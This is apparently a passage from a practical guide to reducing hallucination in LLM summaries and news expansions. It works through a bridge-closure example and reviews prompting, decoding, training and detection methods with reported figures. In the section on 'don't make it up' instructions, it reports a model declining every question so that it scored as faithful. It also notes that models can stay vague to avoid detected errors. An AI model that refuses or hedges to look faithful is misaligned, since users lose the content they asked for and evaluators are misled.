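A single score can hide which of these problems a text has. With Kochelka and colleagues' judge prompt, for example, a text gets 4 out of 5 for either one missing fact or one small unsupported claim. The prompt's checking rules are still useful. The judge must treat every field as true, however odd, and use no outside knowledge. It must also accept paraphrases, and it can call a relation reversed only if the meaning is reversed, not just the word order.

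A checker can apply the same rules and keep the results separate:

1. Turn the source into fields that each state one relation. If the writer had only keywords, ask whoever supplied them for the facts.
2. Count how many of the required words appear. A program can do this if it has a list of acceptable forms for each word, as in *NeuroLogic Decoding* (2020), a later method for forcing words into a text.
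3. Mark each field as correct, wrong or missing in the text.
4. List the claims that no field supports or contradicts, and remove any that the task allows.
5. Report the counts for coverage, relations and added facts separately.

Here are three possible outputs for the Fernby fields:

- **A:** Station Road reopened on 3 March after £420,000 of work on Mill Lane bridge.
- **B:** Mill Lane bridge will close from 3 March for £420,000 of repairs, and buses will use Station Road.
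- **C:** Mill Lane bridge will close from 3 March for repairs to cracked arches, and buses will use Station Road.

| Output | Required words | Fields correct | Fields wrong | Fields missing | Added facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 of 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Output A gets the cost right, but it is wrong about whether the work falls before or after 3 March, leaves out the buses and adds the reopening of Station Road. A program that checks only for the required words would rate A as highly as B and above C. An editor could fix C by replacing the mention of cracked arches with the cost, but would have to rewrite A.

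If there are no facts behind the keywords, as in a language exercise, the checker can score only coverage and plausibility, as CommonGen does.

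## Reducing hallucination at each stage of the work

If a model adds cracked arches to an article about Mill Lane bridge, an editor can delete them. Changing the source, the prompt, the way the program picks tokens or the model's training can make such additions less likely. Each of these methods has a drawback, such as missing facts, clumsier sentences or more work for an editor.

### Supplying more facts

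The Fernby notice supplies only about five of the claims in a 50-claim article. Suppose a reporter adds the inspection report, the bus timetable and a council statement, which supply another 20 claims. The share that must come from elsewhere falls from 90% to 50%. If the editor also halves the article to 25 claims, that share falls to zero.

This arithmetic shows only that the model no longer has to add anything, but it may still do so. Extra documents can also introduce errors, since hallucination rates on Vectara's newer articles generally rose with length. It is best to add only the documents the article needs and to state which one takes precedence if they disagree.

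### Setting a maximum length

The evidence that a length limit in the prompt reduces hallucination is weaker than it first appears. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, had models summarise 100 Arabic articles, first with no limit and then in at most 50 words. Five LLM judges compared each summary with its article. For the five models tested both ways, 7.28% of the verdicts were "inaccurate" without the limit and 5.04% with it.

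The result looks different when each judge has its own row:

| Judge | No limit | 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| ALLaM | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Jais 70B | 17.8% | 18.2% |

The whole improvement comes from Llama, which rated 67 of the unlimited summaries inaccurate and 11 of the short ones. The other four judges together gave 115 such verdicts in each test. The length limit may have prevented errors that only Llama detected, or Llama may judge long summaries more strictly. Alotaibi and colleagues report that the drop is statistically significant, but their analysis treats five verdicts on the same summary as independent.

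The researchers also acknowledge that a shorter summary has less room for errors, so a lower error rate per summary doesn't mean that the model makes fewer errors per claim. The study also doesn't establish how much information the limit removed. As evidence that short summaries can stay complete, the researchers cite a completeness score of 0.798 for ALLaM, an Arabic model. However, that is the average score ALLaM gave as a judge. The summaries it wrote averaged 0.465.

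For an expansion, the prompt should set a maximum length, such as "no more than 50 words", so that the model can stop when it runs out of facts.

### Leaving marked gaps

A news article may need a quotation that the reporter doesn't have yet. The prompt can tell the model to mark the place:

> If the article needs a fact or quotation that isn't in the notice, write a short description of it in square brackets. Do not guess.

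The Fernby article might then read:

> Mill Lane bridge will close on 3 March for six weeks of repairs costing £420,000. [Reason for repairs needed.] Buses will use Station Road. [Quotation from the council needed.]

Leaving a gap in square brackets gives the model something to write other than a guess, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. A program can search for the brackets and block publication until someone has filled or deleted every gap. Someone also needs to check the description in the brackets, because "[name of the engineer who found the cracks]" still contains an invented event. Gaps are less useful in a summary, which can usually leave out whatever the source doesn't mention.

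### Telling the model not to make things up

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, measured how telling models not to invent answers affected their responses to questions about long documents. They inserted invented facts into text based on Balzac's novels and asked four models 30 questions at a time. Some answers were stated in the text, some could be inferred from it, and some were missing. They compared two prompts, both of which allowed clear inferences. The second also told the models to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the information was missing, and ended with "Don't make it up."

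The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the extra instruction, averaged over texts of different lengths.

| Model | Stated facts | Inferences | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4 → 98.0 | 98.5 → 98.9 | 86.5 → 87.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 92.1 | 74.1 → 89.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7 → 78.8 | 58.5 → 58.0 | 83.2 → 82.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4 → 98.7 | 93.6 → 94.0 | 86.7 → 91.2 |

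DeepSeek became better at recognising missing information with almost no loss elsewhere, while Gemini and Claude barely changed. GPT-5 mini improved the most but also overlooked more of the facts that were there. With the longest texts it could accept, its score for missing information rose from 73% to 90%, but its scores fell from 89% to 72% for stated facts and from 88% to 68% for inferences.

Some of that apparent faithfulness came from declining to answer. In one test, most of the inserted facts were near the middle of the longest text. With the extra instruction, GPT-5 mini scored 0% on stated facts, 0% on inferences and 100% on missing information, the same scores a model would get by replying "Not mentioned" to every question. Without the instruction, GPT-5 mini scored 60%, 60% and 80%. This was a single quiz, and with the facts arranged differently GPT-5 mini scored 0%, 0% and 100%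 even under the ordinary prompt, so the instruction isn't the only cause.

The extra text both prohibited guessing and provided a standard way to decline, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also tested answers to questions, not summaries or articles. A model writing those could avoid errors by staying vague instead of declining, and its answer rate wouldn't reveal the problem. Anyone testing such an instruction should list the facts the text must contain and count how many appear. The prompt can also tell the model to leave out any information it doesn't have and write the rest.

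### Context-aware decoding

Prompts leave the choice of words to the model's usual probabilities. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues published in 2024, changes those probabilities to favour the source over what the model learned in training. It starts from the score used earlier to separate the two, which is the log probability of a token with the source minus its log probability without it. The method multiplies this difference by a number, a, and adds it to the log probability with the source:

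log p(with) + a × [log p(with) − log p(without)]

= (1 + a) × log p(with) − a × log p(without)

Undoing the logarithms gives

adjusted probability ∝ p(with)¹⁺ᵃ / p(without)ᵃ

The program divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1. If a is 0, nothing changes, and increasing a gives the source more influence.

Suppose a model summarising the Fernby notice has written "The bridge will stay shut until". It could continue with "mid-April", which is right, or with "further", the start of the familiar phrase "further notice". With a = 0.5 and invented probabilities, the calculation is:

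| Next word | Without the notice | With the notice | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| mid-April | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45¹·⁵ / 0.10⁰·⁵ = 0.95 |
| further | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50¹·⁵ / 0.70⁰·⁵ = 0.42 |

Before the adjustment, "further" was slightly more likely than "mid-April". If we consider only these two words, the adjustment raises the chance of "mid-April" from 47% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.42), or about 69%.

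The method does little about additions that the source neither encourages nor discourages. If "disruption" has a probability of 0.45 both with and without the notice, its adjusted value is still 0.45, so an invented apology can remain in the output. The method can also make the text less fluent by making odd words too likely. A word whose probability is 0.01 with the notice and 0.0001 without it gets an adjusted value of 0.1, ten times its original probability. The program also has to calculate two sets of probabilities for every token, and many commercial services don't provide access to them.

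### Going back and declining

PINOCCHIO, an older method, rejects words. King, Shen and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Don't Say What You Don't Know* for BART, a summariser that often filled in missing details of the kind its training examples usually contained. For example, a BBC article about Cheltenham Town signing a footballer didn't give his first name or position. BART's summary called him "midfielder Scott Graham", but his first name was Brian and he was a striker.

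PINOCCHIO adds these steps to beam search, the method that develops several candidate texts at once:

1. Take the most likely next tokens and run eight simple checks on each. They test whether the model is confident, whether it is attending to similar words in the source, and whether the token is a common word such as "the".
2. Allow any token that passes at least one check.
3. If none of them passes, delete the last token of each candidate and try a different one.
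4. If the program has had to go back more than twice and the model is still very uncertain, produce no summary.

Human annotators rated summaries of BBC articles and descriptions of scientific concepts based on research papers:

| Material and method | Texts written | Fully faithful | Fluency out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC articles, BART | 282 | 81 (28.7%) | 4.79 |
| BBC articles, PINOCCHIO | 211 | 89 (42.2%) | 4.65 |
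| Scientific concepts, BART | 268 | 56 (20.9%) | 4.54 |
| Scientific concepts, PINOCCHIO | 207 | 82 (39.6%) | 4.34 |

King and colleagues describe this as an average improvement of 67%, which is the relative rise in the percentages. For the BBC articles, PINOCCHIO wrote only eight more faithful summaries than BART, so much of the rise came from writing fewer summaries overall. The gain was larger for the scientific descriptions, where PINOCCHIO wrote 26 more faithful texts from a smaller total.

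How often PINOCCHIO refuses depends heavily on the material. On larger test sets, it declined to summarise 26% of the BBC articles and 60% of the scientific concepts, but only 0.4% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, whose summaries stay closer to the source. An editor would have to produce the missing summaries some other way. The settings also need adjusting by hand for each kind of text, and the ones used for BART didn't work on another summariser.

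### Replacing words as the model writes

LORE, short for "logit rewriting", has an entailment classifier check the text after each new token. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, use attention to find the part of the source that the model is drawing on. If that part doesn't entail what the model has written from it, the program looks for replacement tokens that would raise the classifier's score. It then mixes the two sets of probabilities:

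new probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α × replacement probability

The best α in the tests was 0.4, which gives the model slightly more weight than the replacements. In one summary of a speech therapy study, LORE changed "speech tasks" to "speech samples", the term used in the human-written summary.

Yu and colleagues tested LORE on summaries of one aspect of a document, such as the method of a study. On speech therapy papers, an LLM judge preferred a small DeepSeek model's summaries to human-written ones 67.1% of the time when the model didn't use LORE and 71.0% when it did. These preferences reflect overall quality, so they don't show how many hallucinations LORE removed.

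The researchers estimate that LORE increases computation by about 75% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters but only 14% for one with 7 billion, because the classifier stays the same size. LORE can change the next word but can't go back and delete earlier ones, so if the model has begun a sentence about cracks in the arches, LORE can't remove it.

Context-Fidelity Boosting is a simpler method that adds a bonus to the score of every token that appears in the source, before the model converts the scores into probabilities. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested three versions in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*: a fixed bonus, one that grows with the influence of the source on the model's predictions, and one that also favours the source words most relevant at that moment.

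With Llama 3 8B, the second version scored 66.9 out of 100 on an automatic test of factual consistency for summaries of BBC articles, compared with 45.8 for context-aware decoding. When human annotators rated texts from three methods, including summaries and answers to questions, the third version averaged 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 3.82 for context-aware decoding, and the two were almost equally fluent. Neither comparison includes the same models writing normally, so we can't tell from these results how much an editor would gain by switching to the method.

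The bonus depends on which words a sentence uses, regardless of whether the sentence is true. The false sentence "The bus diversion will cost £420,000" gets much the same help as the true one about the repairs. Neither "mid-April" nor "further" is in the notice, so the method wouldn't favour one over the other, and a useful deduction would get no help.

Boosting also works poorly when the source contradicts what the model has learned. When the source contained altered facts, Llama 3 8B answered questions in line with the source about 35% of the time with a fixed bonus, 58% with context-aware decoding and 87% with a version of context-aware decoding that adjusts its own strength. The self-adjusting version would be the better choice for a notice with a surprising repair cost.

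### Training on correct and corrupted summaries

Besides cleaning training examples, as Hegselmann and colleagues did, developers can show a model what to avoid. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) paired each human-written summary with a corrupted copy. They replaced names and other details with false ones and had a language model reword some sentences to add unsupported claims. A Fernby pair might match "Mill Lane bridge will close for repairs" with the corrupted "Mill Lane bridge will close for repairs after engineers found cracks."

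The training method, direct preference optimisation, compares the model with a copy of itself from before the training. For each pair it calculates

m = β × [log(p_new(good) / p_old(good)) − log(p_new(bad) / p_old(bad))]

loss = −log(1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ))

and adjusts the model to reduce the loss. At the start, m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.5, the value in the study, a model that has become twice as likely to write the good summary and half as likely to write the bad one has a loss of 0.41.

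Lakara and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. GPT-4o then split their summaries into statements and judged how many the source supported:

| Parameters | Before training | Trained on good summaries only | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 72% | 73% | 77% |
| 1.5 billion | 81% | 84% | 86% |
| 3 billion | 91% | 93% | 93% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 96% | 96% |

The corrupted copies helped the two smallest models but made no visible difference to the others. Even the five-point gain for the smallest model is uncertain, since the reported standard deviation of its score after training is four points. The improvement didn't come from leaving more out, because GPT-4o's completeness ratings stayed about the same for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and rose for the other three.

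Subtle corruption worked best. The smallest model reached 77% when the bad copies had false details and one sentence with additions, but only 71% when the additions affected at least half of the text. A model trained on obvious errors may learn to recognise a difference in style instead of checking the facts. Someone with a large commercial model has little reason to copy this procedure, but it could help an organisation that has to run a small model on its own computers.

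### Training a model to copy

Models that copy more of a source's wording tend to hallucinate less. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, found this pattern in answers to 839 questions and tried to train models to copy. They measured copying in two ways:

coverage = words in copied fragments / words in the answer

density = sum of the squared lengths of the fragments / words in the answer

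"Mill Lane bridge will close for six weeks" combines fragments of three, two and three words from the notice. Its coverage is 8/8, or 1, and its density is (9 + 4 + 9)/8, or 2.75. The first sentence of the notice, copied whole, has the same coverage but a density of 13. The false sentence "Station Road will close for six weeks" also has full coverage, so a high score doesn't prove that a text is faithful.

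To make the training data, the researchers generated several answers to each question, some with prompts that encouraged copying, and used detectors and an LLM judge to select the better ones. They then trained models to prefer faithful answers with more copying. They used only 365 questions with their source passages, and each question produced about five pairs of answers.

On FaithEval, a test with deliberately false source passages, the trained Llama 3 8B gave the source's answer 92.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method, which used 18,000 training examples. But 241 of the model's 365 training questions came from FaithEval, though the researchers excluded them from the test. ConFiQA is a fairer comparison because they didn't use it for training. On its three sets of altered questions, the model scored 5 to 9 points higher than the best rival that also hadn't trained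 on ConFiQA.

Copying helps less when the answer requires interpretation. Training raised Llama 3's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9% on medical questions that experts had found clear, but only from 48.9% to 51.3% on questions they had needed to discuss. A newer Llama model got slightly worse on the latter. All these tests involve answering questions, so the gains may not carry over to summaries. Expanding a synopsis also can't rely mainly on copied words.

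The copying prompts also work without any training, but the strictest one makes the text less fluent. It has the model select sentences from the source and put them in order. With Mistral 7B, this raised the average faithfulness score from 77.6 to 87.7 out of 100, but it also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the wording, from 26.8 to 47.3. A less strict version, in which one copy of the model writes and another suggests revisions for up to five rounds, scored 87.3 for faithfulness with a perplexity of 21.0. It avoided the loss of fluency but required more computing.

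### Checking and correcting the finished text

After the model has finished writing, a detector can check for unsupported claims, but its false alarms take up an editor's time. The best detector that Lakara and colleagues built from a 3-billion-parameter model found 77% of the summaries in RAGTruth that contained hallucinations. Only 32% of the summaries it flagged contained any, so an editor would have to read about three flagged summaries to find one that did.

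Links to the source make this reading faster. A user can prompt the model to add a short quotation from the notice after each sentence, and a program can confirm that the notice contains it. A person or a detector still has to check whether the quotation supports the sentence. Asking for citations doesn't reliably make the text more faithful. In the tests by Long and colleagues, faithfulness scores were 3 to 9 points higher with prompts that required citations than with ordinary prompts for three models, but 17 points lower for Mistral 7B.

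Automatic correction has had mixed results. King and colleagues found that a program trained to correct finished summaries changed only about 5% of the summaries of BBC articles. After they subtracted the changes that made a summary worse from those that improved one, the net improvement was 15% of the changes, or less than 1% of all summaries. That program is now old, and a modern language model can rewrite much more freely. When Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4's rewrites, their overall quality was about the same as LORE's. LORE's summaries were more faithful, while GPT-4's were more concise because it could delete whole phrases.

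A corrector is easier to control if it receives one flagged claim at a time, along with the source and a short instruction:

> If the notice contradicts this claim, correct it from the notice. If the notice doesn't mention it, delete it. Change nothing else.

This would turn "six months" into "six weeks" and remove the cracks. Deletion is safer than asking the corrector for a better explanation, which could produce another invention. But deletion can leave very little text. The corrected version needs another check for new errors and for sentences that no longer make sense.

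Human reviewers can concentrate on what the detector flags if it misses few errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries contain hallucinations and GPT-6 Sol makes mistakes at the rates that Liu and colleagues measured. It would flag 94 of those 100 and 259 of the faithful summaries. An editor who read all 353 and fixed every error would reduce the hallucination rate from 10% to 0.6% without reading the other 647. Someone should still read a random sample of the 647 to check whether the detector is missing more than expected.

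Before an article is published, someone should check every quotation, name, number and causal claim, regardless of the detector's result. It helps if the reviewer can see the source beside the text and has the authority to cut any sentence that nobody can confirm.

### Choosing steps for each task

The best combination depends on what the output may add. These are reasonable starting points for someone who uses a commercial model and can't change its decoding or training:

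| Task | Before writing | After writing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Forbid additions, set a maximum length and list the facts to include | Check each claim against the source, then look for omissions | Helpful explanations and deductions may disappear |
| Expansion | Supply more material, shorten the article and allow marked gaps | Check every addition and search for quotations word for word | The article is shorter, and someone has to fill the gaps |
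| Writing from keywords | Turn the keywords into data fields | Check the relations between the fields | Someone has to supply the facts, and the wording is less free |

Decoding methods and training for faithfulness suit summaries best, because everything in a summary should come from the source. In an expansion, favouring the source's words could lead to repetition once the model has used all the facts. Bare keywords provide little information for these methods to use. Boosting would help the model include "Station Road" but wouldn't show whether the road is open, and LORE's classifier would label almost every sentence unsupported. Requiring particular words has the same weakness, as experiments by Mao and colleagues showed.

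A rule against inference can also remove useful deductions, such as the date the bridge reopens, unless the prompt allows calculations from the source's dates and amounts.

The gains from different steps don't simply add up, because two steps may prevent the same errors. A newspaper can measure each step's effect by changing one step at a time and testing every version on the same notices. For each version, it should record the hallucination rate, the share of required facts in the text and the minutes spent editing. These records would show, for example, whether adding "don't make it up" to the prompt halved the hallucination rate but also made a third of the summaries omit the bus diversion.
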